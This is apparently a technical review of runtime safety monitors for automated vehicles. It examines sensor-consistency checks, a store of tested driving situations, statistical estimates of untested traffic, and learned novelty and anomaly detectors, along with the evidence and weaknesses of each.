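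These results show that the monitor can work at low speed, but they are closer to a calibration than a test because the team tuned the parameters on the same runs it reports. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* gives no rate for missed obstacles or false stops. The two measures of success also conflict, because a stronger filter removes more ghost points but may also remove a thin pole or a low object on the road. The paper reports that the height filter does not always separate the ground reliably from the rest. The team tested only parts of the planned delivery scenario on the track and left moving obstacles to later work.

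The LogiSmile demonstration took place in 2022 in an enclosed parking area in Hamburg. By then PLUTO had two laser scanners at the front and a camera at each end. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* describes how the team parked a car so close to the planned route that PLUTO could not pass in its normal mode. The monitor detected the car in the safety area and triggered an emergency stop, and PLUTO halted 1 m away. The remote operator looked at the scene and switched to a restricted mode with a lower speed and a smaller safety area. PLUTO then drove through the gap and reached its next delivery point.

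The stop was correct under the monitor's rule, yet there was room to pass. A margin wide enough to absorb errors in normal driving will block a van in narrow streets lined with parked cars. Shrinking the area at lower speed is reasonable because the braking distance also shrinks. In Hamburg, however, a person decided to shrink it, and one successful passage is weak evidence of how often a fleet would need such help.

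### Comparing perception models

The safety area shows whether something is in the way, but not whether the perception software has correctly classified a pedestrian. The planning software needs the correct classification to predict where the person will go. To check the classification directly, a monitor would need the right answer to compare it with, which isn't available on the road.

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* makes up for the missing answer by requiring the perception system to detect the objects inside the safety area consistently from at least two different sources of sensor data. One model works on camera images and the other on LiDAR data. A 2016 accident mentioned in the paper shows why different sensors help. Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a lorry with white sides against a bright sky, and the driver missed it too. A laser scanner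 can succeed where a camera fails because it measures distance and does not depend on the contrast between the lorry and the sky.

Each model produces a list of objects with their class, height, width, distance, time of detection and a confidence value. The monitor then works through four steps:

1. It discards objects outside the safety area.
2. It removes objects whose time of detection is older than a set limit, because the two sensors run at different rates.
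3. It compares each object on one list with each object on the other by class, distance, width and height, and marks two objects as matched if every difference is within its tolerance.
4. It reports the lists as consistent if every object has a match or both lists are empty, and as inconsistent otherwise.

Limiting the comparison to the safety area avoids many irrelevant alarms. Laser scanners usually have a longer range and a wider field of view than cameras, so the full lists would nearly always differ.

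The tolerances come from the hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers work out how the vehicle could cause harm and how serious that harm would be. The paper gives no values, but an engineer might derive one from the stopping-distance example. If the safety area has a 1 m margin, an error of more than 1 m in an object's distance could use up the margin, so the distance tolerance should be less than 1 m. With a tolerance of 0.5 m, a pedestrian at 5.2 m on one list matches a pedestrian at 5.5 m on the other. If the second list has the pedestrian at 6.0 m, the monitor reports an inconsistency.

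Elsewhere the same paper attributes the tolerances to empirical tests during development. A hazard analysis establishes how much disagreement between two sensors is dangerous, while tests establish how much is normal when both are working. The method works only if the normal differences are smaller than the dangerous ones. Otherwise the engineer has to choose between constant false alarms and a tolerance too loose to catch real errors.

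Differences in measurement time also use up part of the tolerance. At 20 km/h the vehicle moves 0.56 m in a tenth of a second, so two perfect sensors that measure the same parked car a tenth of a second apart will disagree by more than the example's 0.5 m tolerance, unless the software corrects for the vehicle's own movement.

The published algorithm has some further weaknesses that an implementer should fix:

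- **Delay.** An object without a match leads to an alarm only when it passes the time limit. If the limit is half a second, a van at 20 km/h drives another 2.8 m before the monitor reacts, and the safety area has to be longer by that amount.
- **Missing direction.** The attributes named for the comparison do not include whether an object is on the left or the right. If the camera model detects only a pedestrian on the left and the LiDAR model only one on the right, at the same distance, the monitor could match two different people and report that all is well.
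- **Double matches.** Nothing prevents one LiDAR object from matching two camera objects. When two pedestrians walk side by side and the LiDAR model detects only one, both camera detections may find a partner.
- **The edge of the area.** The monitor filters before it compares. If the area ends at 5.8 m and the models place the same object at 5.7 m and 5.9 m, one list keeps it and the other drops it, which produces an alarm about two models that agree.

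Assigning each object at most one partner, comparing positions in two dimensions, and filtering after the comparison would deal with most of these problems.

### The model-car evaluation

The TU Clausthal team evaluated this monitor in 2024 on a one-eighth-scale model car. They added a stereo camera and a LiDAR camera, a small laser device they chose because the car's battery could not power a full laser scanner. They aligned both sensors to the rear axle so that the two object lists used the same coordinates. Both perception models used the same compact object detector, YOLO Nano. It draws a labelled box around each object in an image but does not measure distance, so the team calculated the distances from the LiDAR camera's measurements.

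They ran three scenarios, all with a stationary car and stationary objects. The pedestrian was a wooden dummy.

| Object in front of the car | Inside the safety area? | Detected by | Monitor's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dummy | No | LiDAR camera only | Consistent |
| Dummy | Yes | LiDAR camera only | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light | Yes | Both | Consistent |

All three verdicts were as expected. The dummy caused no alarm outside the safety area, because both lists were empty after filtering, but it did cause one inside the area. This confirms that the filter and the comparison work in simple cases.

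The tests are weak evidence for anything more. No scenario includes a moving object, a moving car, or two detections that differ by slightly more or less than the tolerance. A stationary car has no braking distance, so the tests did not show how well the comparison works as the safety area grows. The paper's two hypotheses are that the monitor recognises consistent lists and that it recognises inconsistent ones, but each scenario was built to produce a known answer, and the paper reports no error rates. It also leaves the vehicle's reaction to an inconsistency for future work.

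The camera and LiDAR models were less independent than their names suggest. They used the same type of detector, and the distances on both lists appear to come from the LiDAR camera. If so, comparing distances could not reveal an error in that sensor, because the error would shift both values together.

The most important omitted case is a dummy inside the safety area that neither model detects. The outcome can be worked out from the algorithm without an experiment. Both lists would be empty, so the monitor would report them as consistent, just as it would on an open road.

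### When the models agree and are wrong

Agreement between models is useful evidence only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose two models each miss one pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both models miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of each model's misses have a common cause, such as a posture absent from both sets of training data, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 1,000 cases, roughly ten times as often, and comparing their outputs does not reveal the error.

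Using different sensors reduces the overlap between the two models' failures but does not remove it. Developers may train both models on recordings from the same drives, in the same cities and weather, with labels from the same people. An object that is rare on those drives will then be unfamiliar to both models. An assessor should therefore ask for the rate at which the models fail together, measured on labelled data, as well as the accuracy of each one.

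If each model misses one pedestrian in 100, and the misses are independent, the two models will disagree on about 2% of pedestrians. The monitor cannot determine which model is right, so the only cautious response is to treat every disagreement as a possible obstacle. In the 2026 test-car trial, a poster of a car made the two models disagree, and the vehicle stopped.

Aslam and colleagues compare the problem to a Byzantine failure, in which a component of a computing system fails arbitrarily and sends out conflicting information. In their design, a majority of independent perception models must confirm every object in the safety area before the software combines their outputs, and a "voter" excludes any model that deviates too far from the others. However, their test vehicle had only two models. A majority then requires both models to agree, so the vote is equivalent to the earlier comparison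 and cannot identify which model is faulty.

A third model makes a majority vote possible. If one model misses a pedestrian and the other two detect the person, the vehicle can exclude the faulty output and drive on without an emergency stop. But the majority can also be wrong. If three independent models each miss one pedestrian in 100, at least two miss the same person in about 3 of 10,000 cases, and the vote then overrules any model that was right. With two such models and a stop at every disagreement, the vehicle misses a pedestrian without warning only when both models do, which happens in 1 of 10,000 cases. The third model therefore reduces interruptions but increases the number of pedestrians missed without warning, and errors with a common cause make such misses more likely still. A designer can limit this risk by handling different kinds of error in different ways. For example, the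 vehicle could slow down whenever even one model reports a person in its path, and use the majority only to decide what class an object belongs to.

Unlike another trained model, a check that does not rely on learning is not affected by gaps in the training data. Aslam and colleagues propose a second perception path of this kind. It groups neighbouring laser points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them within fixed size limits, using a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. Engineers can inspect these rules line by line. The rules can still miss some objects, such as a person lying on the road, who does not look much like an upright cylinder. A failed laser scanner would disable this path along with the LiDAR model. The team intends the path as a fallback for when the learned models become unreliable, but has not yet validated the switch to it.

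The LiDAR detector from the delivery vans is an even simpler check of the same kind, since it needs no shapes or classes. In the perception monitor, Aslam and colleagues use the safety area only to select which objects to compare, and no longer require it to be free of obstacles. A pedestrian whom both models miss therefore causes no alarm, although the older monitor would have stopped the van for any sufficiently large cluster of points in its path. Running both checks side by side would cover this case with little overhead. If both object lists are empty but the laser scanner measures something solid inside the safety area, the vehicle should brake. It would sometimes brake for a drifting plastic bag, because the simple check cannot distinguish harmless objects from people.

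## Recording which situations were tested

Mauritz's original quantitative monitor uses a list of abstract situations from passed tests, called the tested situation knowledge. Unlike the qualitative monitor, it needs no traffic rules.

### From the test suite to the road

The monitor has a recording mode, which builds the list during simulated tests, and a comparison mode, which uses the list while the car drives. The procedure has five steps:

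1. Engineers run the test suite in simulation with the monitors connected.
2. In every processing cycle, the quantitative monitor adds the current abstract situation to a file for that test, unless the file already contains it.
3. Engineers discard the files of all failed tests.
4. When the car starts, the monitor loads the remaining files into one store and removes situations that occur in more than one file.
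5. The monitor switches to comparison mode. In every cycle it looks for the current situation in the store, and if the situation is missing, it raises an alarm and writes a log entry.

Because each test has its own file, engineers can add or drop a test without rerunning the others, or load only the tests that suit the roads where the car will drive.

The store is not updated while the car is on the road. If the car meets a new situation and nothing bad happens, the same situation will raise an alarm again next time. This is sensible because nobody has judged how the car behaved, and getting through a situation once by luck would otherwise count as passing a test.

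Step 3 discards a lot of data. In one test, the assistant broke a rule in 103 of 1,360 cycles, so none of the 14 situations recorded in that test were added to the store. Keeping the other cycles would be risky, though, because a violation may result from a decision made several seconds earlier.

### When two situations count as the same

Two abstract situations are equal only if every entry has the same value in both, including the distance band of each surrounding vehicle. One extra car therefore makes a situation new, even if the car does not affect the manoeuvre.

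The programmer has to write an equality function to compare records like this one. The list of vehicles is hard to compare because Mauritz's data structure gives every vehicle an identification number, and two identical scenes may contain different numbers or list the vehicles in a different order. A function that compared the numbers or the order would miss many matches. One solution is to leave out the numbers and sort the vehicles by their other values before comparing.

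The lane change assistant's monitor compares the current situation with each stored one in turn, so checking takes longer as the store grows. This hardly matters for a few dozen situations, but for a large store, a programmer could compute a hash (a short code derived from the whole record) and look that up directly. Mauritz also suggests using hashes, but to save memory.

He also allows a looser comparison based on probabilities. The Fraunhofer IESE flyer *Runtime Scenario Identification for Autonomous Vehicles* describes such a tool, which groups recorded scenarios with a neural network and treats outliers as new. Exact matching produces more alarms, but an engineer can always trace an alarm to the entry that caused it.

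The monitor also keeps a short history in a ring buffer, a list of fixed length in which each new situation replaces the oldest. When either monitor raises an alarm, the log records the current situation and the buffer's contents, so engineers can see what led up to the alarm. In the A2 recording, the monitor processed about 20 situations per second, so a buffer of 200 entries would cover about ten seconds. The history is used only in the log, and the comparison uses a single moment.

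### What the test suite left in the store

A project partner designed eight test scenarios from the assistant's requirements. Each scenario fixes the road layout, the number of other vehicles and roughly what they do, and its test cases set the exact numbers. In the first scenario, the car comes up behind one slower vehicle on a two-lane highway. In its three test cases, the car drives at 130 km/h and the other vehicle at 100 km/h, the initial gap is 100 m or 50 m, and the road is straight or curved with a radius of 900 m. The eight scenarios produced 24 test cases, none with more than four other vehicles.

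| Stage | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Observations in all 24 tests, one per cycle | 25,155 |
| Distinct situations, counted separately in each test and added up | 301 |
| Situations that the monitor managed to save | 266 |
| Saved situations from the 16 tests that the qualitative monitor passed | 166 |
| Situations left after removing duplicates between tests | 77 |

The comparison mode used the last figure, 77. The thesis also mistakenly gives 734 as the number of recorded situations, because two totals in the results table are swapped. The column of recorded situations adds up to 266, and 734 is the number of observations in which the qualitative monitor found a violation.

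One chapter of the thesis also says that the store came from 22 accepted tests. The project partner did accept 22 tests by hand, but according to the case study chapter, only the qualitative monitor's verdict determined which recordings to keep. That monitor judged 16 tests as passed, including the two that the partner had judged as failed.

Those two tests supplied 36 of the 166 recordings. One of them, in which the assistant failed to cross a convoy to reach its exit, supplied 24, more than any other test in the suite. If the car later meets a similar convoy before an exit, the quantitative monitor may report the situation as tested, even though the assistant failed that test. Mauritz defines a test as successful only if both the monitor and an engineer approve it. Under that definition, 14 tests and 130 recordings would have remained before duplicates were removed.

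The store also lacked some recordings it should have contained. The qualitative monitor's false alarms about ramps and lane markings excluded five tests and their 63 recordings. The five included both tests in which the car joins a highway from an on-ramp, so the store had no recordings of that manoeuvre. Another 35 situations were not saved because the software wrote files too slowly. Missing recordings cause needless alarms on the road, but recordings from a failed test are worse because they can suppress an alarm that the car should raise.

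### What a match proves

A match proves that the same description occurred in at least one cycle of a stored test. If engineers selected the tests properly, the match also proves that the assistant passed that test.

A passed test applies to one concrete version of the situation. In one test, a second car starts 250 m behind the assistant's car and drives 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) faster, which puts it in the lower speed band. On the road, the same description also fits a car that is 4.9 m/s faster, at any distance within the same band. Nobody has tested that version, so the reliability of the match depends on how the bands were chosen.

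The store does not record how often a situation occurred or how long it lasted. A situation that appeared for one cycle, which averaged about 35 milliseconds in these tests, therefore counts as much as one that lasted half a minute. Situations from the end of a test are especially weak evidence. If the assistant starts a lane change just before the simulation stops, the test can pass without showing how the manoeuvre ends.

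The recorded situations also leave out the order of events. Suppose the tests include the car overtaking a vehicle in the right-hand lane at a speed difference of 3 m/s. The other vehicle is first in front, then alongside, then behind, always in the lower speed band. Now suppose that on the road a vehicle passes the car on the right at the same speed difference. It is first behind, then alongside, then in front, again always in the lower band. If the rest of the scene is the same, all three situations match ones from the tests. The monitor gives no warning, even though no test contained a vehicle passing on the right, and such a vehicle might well cut in ahead of the car.

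Repeated lane changes create a similar gap. A car that moves left, right and left again within a few seconds may be in a tested situation the whole time.

A designer could narrow this gap by storing pairs of successive situations as well as single ones. The 77 situations allow 77 × 76 = 5,852 ordered pairs, so a small test suite would cover a much smaller share of the pairs than of the situations, and alarms would become more frequent. In research on test generation, *STADA* (2026) similarly extends an earlier measure, which counted individual scenes, to specifications that describe how a scene develops over time.

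### Estimating what remains unseen

Engineers would like to know before release how often the car will meet a situation that is missing from their records. A simple statistical method, the Good-Turing estimate, gives an answer under certain conditions. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. The formula is:

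estimated unseen share = f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of situations that occurred exactly once.

In an invented example, an engineer picks 1,000 moments at random from a year of driving by a large fleet and converts each into an abstract situation.

| How often a situation occurred | Number of situations | Observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once | 60 | 60 |
| 2 to 9 times | 50 | 200 |
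| 10 times or more | 20 | 740 |
| Total | 130 | 1,000 |

The estimate is 60 / 1,000, or 6%. Even if the car passed tests in all 130 situations, about one moment in 17 on the road would still involve an untested situation.

This works because each observation can be treated as the next moment on the road, with the other 999 as the record so far. For 940 observations, the situation also occurs among the other 999, and for 60 it doesn't, so about 6% of the next moments should be new too. This figure is a share of driving time and can't be used to work out how many situations are missing. The 6% could consist of a few hundred situations or a hundred thousand very rare ones.

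The sample has to come from the traffic in which the car will drive. Engineers choose test cases deliberately, so applying the formula to a test suite would at best predict how often another test of the same kind produces something new. To find out how much real traffic a test suite misses, they can compare the store with a road recording and count the matches. They can then use the Good-Turing estimate to predict how much traffic would still be new if they turned everything in the recording into passed tests.

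### Why a continuous drive misleads the estimate

The formula also assumes that observations are independent, but successive moments of a drive are not. The A2 recording contains 7,078 observations but only 1,078 distinct situations, because most situations last several cycles.

Suppose a car meets 100 situations on a drive, each for ten consecutive cycles and never again. No situation appears in exactly one of the 1,000 observations, so the estimate is 0%. Yet every situation was new when it began, and the next one will very probably be new too.

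Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, calculate the size of this error for a simple model. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 1 − p, and otherwise draws at random from a very large number of equally likely states. An observation can be unique only if it differs from the one before, which happens with probability at most p. The estimate therefore averages at most p, while the true unseen share in their example is at least three quarters. With p = 0.05, an engineer would conclude that no more than about 5% of traffic was missing from the recording. A longer recording does not correct the error as long as the possible states far outnumber the observations.

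For each observation, the corrected method leaves out everything within a chosen window before and after it, then checks whether the same situation occurs anywhere in the rest of the recording. The new estimate is the share of observations for which it does not. In the drive with 100 situations, a window of ten cycles on either side raises the estimate from 0% to 100%.

The window has to be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the process. Pananjady and colleagues show that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many mixing times fit into the recording. If the traffic around a car takes 30 seconds to change completely, which is a guess, the A2 recording of just under six minutes contains about 12 mixing times, far too few for a reliable estimate despite its 7,078 observations. Many short samples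 from different days and roads would be better than one long drive. The proof also assumes that the probabilities stay the same throughout, so a recording made in summer cannot support an estimate for snow.

### From unseen traffic to risk

Good-Turing treats a situation as seen after a single occurrence, which is weak evidence for a safety claim. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the method to estimate the share of future observations whose state occurred fewer than τ times in the data. They applied it to movement data from wearable sensors and to 275 hospital admissions. With finely divided states and τ = 5, the share was about 95% in both datasets.

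The exact figures should be treated with some caution. In one of the wearable datasets, each five-second window overlaps the next by half, so the observations are not independent. The calculation also uses each state's observed frequency as its probability, so a state absent from the data adds nothing to the total. Still, when Pal and colleagues refined the description so that the observed states rose from 14 to 44 and then to 78, the poorly supported share also rose. This trend is relevant to driving because finer traffic descriptions also leave more situations untested.

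The paper also splits a system's accuracy into a well-supported part and a poorly supported part. The same sum works for a car's errors:

overall error rate = (1 − B) × error rate in tested situations + B × error rate in untested situations

B is the untested share of traffic. Suppose B is 6% and the car makes a wrong decision in 1 of 1,000 tested situations and 1 of 50 untested ones. The overall error rate is then 0.094% + 0.12% = 0.214%, and more than half of the errors come from the untested 6% of traffic. The Good-Turing method can estimate B, but the error rate in untested situations has to be measured another way, for example by building new tests from a random sample of them.

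A small share of unseen situations is reassuring only if those situations are not much more dangerous than the rest. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that hazards may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with many different hazards that each occur very rarely. In that case, developers can remove every hazard they have found and still leave much of the risk.

### How others measure coverage

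Most work on test coverage starts from a list of possible situations and measures what fraction of them the tests contain, but there is no agreed threshold for that fraction. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, found that participants kept extending their scenario collections with road data and generated scenarios. None reported an established method for deciding when coverage was sufficient.

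Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found researchers define "scene", "situation" and "scenario" inconsistently. Anyone who reports a coverage figure therefore has to supply the list it is based on.

Mauritz's store does not record how many times each situation occurred, but some measures do. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes situation coverage by which situations have been covered and how many times each was generated. Adding a counter to every stored situation would add little overhead. The counter should count separate tests rather than cycles, since a hundred consecutive cycles provide hardly more evidence than one.

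Running more tests of the same kind fills the gaps slowly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that rare road layouts often require very many test cases, and that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts sufficiently. As alternatives, it describes extracting layouts from recorded drives or generating them systematically from a model of the road. Random traffic on a simulated two-lane ring road would likewise never produce a three-lane situation.

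High coverage is possible if the list is short enough. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) collected over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from a highway dataset and reached 100% under certain conditions. It left the completeness of the data to future work, so even at 100%, the next drive may contain something new. With a longer list, the missing entries can be hard to use. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) can enumerate every class of scenario that has not occurred, but warns that engineers will struggle to learn much from a large set of them. Many of the missing combinations may also be impossible on a real road.

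Developers following ISO 21448, the safety standard for hazards without a fault, assess whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is sufficiently small. However, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) observes that the standard provides no metric for the number of such scenarios or how often they occur. In a thesis at the University of Padua, Celin used estimators from biology to calculate how many classes of scenario an automated vehicle may have to handle. Such estimates can indicate how many classes are still unknown, but not how many of those are hazardous, because they count a harmless new arrangement of cars the same as a wrong-way driver.

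## Detecting unfamiliar scenes with learned models

Exact matching suits Mauritz's monitor because an abstract situation has a limited number of entries, each with a few possible values. But a camera image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels contains more than six million colour values, and nearly all of them change from one frame to the next, even on an empty road, because the car moves and the sensor adds noise. A new image would almost never match a tested one, so the monitor would raise an alarm at nearly every frame.

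In novelty detection, a monitor measures how closely each image resembles known images and reports it as new if the difference exceeds a threshold. The TU Clausthal group has tried two kinds of neural network for this, first on handwritten digits and then on street scenes. Most recent work elsewhere scores every pixel separately.

### How an autoencoder reaches a verdict

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it only on known images, and the training reduces the difference between each image and its reconstruction. For an image x with n pixels, the usual reconstruction error is the mean squared difference:

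e(x) = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the image and x̂ᵢ is its brightness in the reconstruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reconstruction that is off by 0.1 at every pixel has an error of 0.01, and one that is off by 0.3 has an error of 0.09. With a threshold of 0.05, the monitor would report "known" for the first and "novel" for the second.

The method works only if the network rebuilds unfamiliar things badly. The short list has room for patterns that recur in the training images, so an unfamiliar shape should come out distorted. But nothing in the training enforces this. A network that has learned to rebuild strokes and edges in general may rebuild an unfamiliar shape just as well, and then the error stays low.

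### Withheld digits

Rausch and colleagues first repeated an experiment by Richter and colleagues. They trained an autoencoder on 30,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors. They then tested it on 100 other digits and 100 letters in unusual typefaces, and it recognised every digit as known and every letter as novel.

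Letters and digits differ greatly in structure, so this test is easy. In traffic, similar images can require different behaviour. Rausch and colleagues give the example of two street scenes with pedestrians, where the car has to stop at a zebra crossing in one and may drive on in the other. To make the test similarly difficult, they removed the digits 2, 3 and 5 from the training data and treated them as novel. A handwritten 3 shares most of its strokes with an 8, which stayed in the training data.

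An ordinary digit classifier, used for comparison, reported an image as novel if it gave no known digit a probability of at least 99%. Each detector was tested on 100 images of known digits and 100 of withheld digits.

| Detector | False alarms on 100 known digits | Misses among 100 withheld digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digit classifier | 3 | 14 |
| Plain autoencoder | about 0 | 83 |
| Redesigned autoencoder | 8 | 8 |
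| Comparison of two classifications | 20 | 0 |

The plain autoencoder flagged letters as unfamiliar, but it reconstructed most of the withheld digits well enough to accept them as familiar. The classifier had the opposite weakness and accepted 69 of 100 letters as digits.

### The design rules

Rausch and colleagues redesigned the autoencoder with three rules that tie its shape to the number of classes the perception software distinguishes. Let n be the number of known classes, f the number of neurons in the middle layer, and l the number of layers including input and output. The first two rules are:

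⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ f ≤ n

2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 ≤ l ≤ 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3

The brackets mean rounding up. With seven known digits, the middle layer should have three to seven neurons and the network seven to nine layers. One way to understand the limits on f is that three on-or-off neurons can form eight patterns, enough to tell seven classes apart, while seven neurons allow one per class. The plain autoencoder had 50 middle neurons, which left plenty of room for details unrelated to the class.

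The third rule makes the layers shrink quickly towards the middle. For a layer s steps in from the input, it can be written as a range for the width h:

2^(L − 2^s + 1) ≤ h ≤ 2^(L − s(s − 1)/2)

L is the base-2 logarithm of the number of input pixels, rounded up, so it is 10 for 784 pixels. The first hidden layer may therefore have 512 to 1,024 neurons and the next one 128 to 512. Rausch and colleagues chose hidden layers of 512, 128, 7, 128 and 512 neurons, the narrowest widths that the third rule allows. An earlier network that followed only the first rule, with hidden layers of 50, 7 and 50 neurons, performed better than the plain autoencoder but not better than the classifier.

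The fall from 83 misses to 8 is far too large to be chance, but the lead over the classifier, 8 misses against 14, could well be due to chance. The team also picked the network by trying several within the permitted range, and the paper describes no separate set of novel images for that choice, so the 8% is probably somewhat optimistic.

It is also unclear how to apply the rules to street scenes. Each digit image has one class, but a street scene contains many objects in different places. Street datasets commonly distinguish 19 classes, for which the first rule gives a middle layer of 5 to 19 neurons. That is almost certainly too few to record where everything is, so the network would reconstruct even familiar streets badly. Rausch and colleagues call for more experiments with the rules and tests on real traffic images.

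### Comparing the image with its reconstruction

The final version keeps the redesigned autoencoder but replaces the pixel error with a comparison of classes. The perception software classifies the original image and the reconstruction, and the monitor reports a novelty if the two classes differ. For example, an autoencoder trained without 3s may reconstruct a 3 as something closer to a 9. If the classifier labels the original an 8 and the reconstruction a 9, the monitor raises an alarm even if few pixels have changed.

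This version caught all 100 withheld digits and all 100 letters. The classifier alone had already rejected 86 of the withheld digits, so the comparison presumably had to catch only the other 14 and the 69 letters.

Zero misses in 100 novel images rules out only miss rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in 100 independent images is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5% for p = 3%. A detector that misses one novel image in 100 on average would still miss none in 37% of such tests. Ruling out miss rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 novel images without a miss.

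Even the 3% figure applies only to more handwritten 2s, 3s and 5s. An assessor has only three examples from which to judge how well the method handles new kinds of digit.

The comparison can also miss unfamiliar scenes. If the perception software labels an overturned lorry "lorry" in both the image and the reconstruction, the monitor reports the scene as known, however strange it looks. Because the same software classifies both, the monitor also misses any error the software makes in both.

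### The first attempt on street scenes

In 2023 the TU Clausthal group moved to real driving images. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* tests GANomaly, which builds on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a discriminator learns to tell a generator's images from real ones, which trains the generator to produce more realistic ones.

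GANomaly's generator is an autoencoder. It compresses an image into a code z and rebuilds the image from z, and a second encoder compresses the reconstruction into a code ẑ. The anomaly score is the distance ‖z − ẑ‖. An unfamiliar object that the generator cannot rebuild should be missing from the reconstruction, so the two codes should differ.

The team first roughly reproduced GANomaly's published results on handwritten digits. They then used Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of street images from different places, times of day and kinds of weather. They treated riders, bicycles, motorcycles and trains as novel and trained on 6,239 images that contained none of them. The test set had 902 normal images and 957 with at least one novel object.

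The method failed on the street images. The team computed the score in two ways, either with the separate encoder for the reconstruction or with the generator's own encoder for both images. The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which results belong to which version. One score flagged about half of the images in each group, which is no better than chance. The other caught 3 of the 957 novel images. The paper lists a sensitivity of 0.98 for this score because it uses "sensitivity" to mean the share of normal images correctly accepted, not the share of novel images caught.

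Both scores benefited from information that a car would not have. The team chose the threshold using 98 of the novel test images and scaled the scores using the lowest and highest values in the whole test set.

The paper also reports an accuracy of 96.3%, but this figure is of no use for a monitor because the team scaled the scores of normal and novel images separately. A monitor would have to classify an image as normal or novel before it could scale the score it needs for that classification.

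The failure occurred mainly because the generator reconstructed motorcycles just as well as everything else, although it had not been trained on any. The data also contributed, because some images were labelled "train" but showed no train, and one train looked much like a block of buildings.

Many of the novel objects were also small, which is a problem for any score that describes a whole image. Suppose a motorcycle covers 1% of the image and the pixel error there is ten times as high as elsewhere. The average error for the image rises by only 9%, and rain or dusk could easily change it by more.

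### Scoring every pixel

Anomaly segmentation avoids this dilution by giving each pixel its own score. Most methods start from a segmentation network, which estimates for every pixel the probability P(k) that it belongs to each known class k, such as road, car or sky. The simplest score is:

s = 1 − max P(k)

A pixel classified as "road" with a probability of 0.95 gets a score of 0.05. If no class has a probability above 0.3, the score is at least 0.7.

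Researchers compare these methods with two main metrics. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous. The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. The comparison below, from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), covers the two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark with withheld test labels. The Anomaly track contains unusual objects of all kinds, and the Obstacle track contains small hazards on the road.

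| Method (year) | Anomaly: average precision | Anomaly: FPR95 | Obstacle: average precision | Obstacle: FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.10% | 40.80% | 5.00% | 12.70% |
| RbA (2023) | 90.90% | 11.60% | 91.80% | 0.50% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.33% | 1.98% | 93.20% | 0.20% |
| UEM (2025) | 95.58% | 4.70% | 94.38% | 0.10% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.88% | 54.33% | 88.90% | 0.30% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.59% | 2.51% | 90.61% | 0.07% |

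Methods have improved since 2022, and the GANomaly study's conclusion no longer describes the field. But no method is best on every benchmark. PixOOD does poorly on the Anomaly track but reaches 93.55% on another benchmark, Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where LARAD reaches 77.81%. The benchmarks are also small. The Anomaly track has 100 test images and the Obstacle track has 327 (Yan and Elger, 2026, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*).

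The methods differ in what they count as an anomaly. Yan and Elger cut out suspicious patches of road and compare them with short text descriptions of the known classes, using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. If CLIP is more than 80% confident that a patch shows a known class, they lower its anomaly score. Mu and colleagues designed their detector, LARAD, to flag familiar things in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone that is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane. They trained it on more than 6,000 images in which they had moved ordinary background objects onto the road. LARAD should flag a road sign lying in the lane, but Yan and Elger's filter might well lower the sign's anomaly score because it belongs to a known class.

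### From pixel scores to alarms

A monitor has to judge a whole scene, so good pixel scores don't guarantee good decisions. In a 1,280 × 720 image, LARAD's FPR95 of 2.51% would correspond to about 23,000 pixels wrongly flagged as anomalous, enough to fill a patch 150 pixels square. Whether they cause an alarm depends on how they cluster and how large a cluster the designer tolerates. Mu and colleagues show LARAD marking a carriage and distant mountains as anomalies.

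Because large objects dominate the pixel count, He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, also scored whole objects using F1, which penalises both missed objects and false ones. On the Anomaly track, their method raised the pixel-level result from 88.7% to 95.1% compared with the method they built on, but the object-level score rose only from 48.6 to 48.7. The improvement seems to have come almost entirely from classifying pixels more accurately, rather than from finding more objects or raising fewer false ones.

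The most serious gap is that standard tests ignore pixels outside the road and pavement, which a car's camera still records. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) scored a smaller version of PixOOD on the Lost and Found dataset with and without those pixels.

| Pixels that count | Average precision | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road region only | 87.46% | 1.81% |
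| Whole image | 0.20% | 70.49% |

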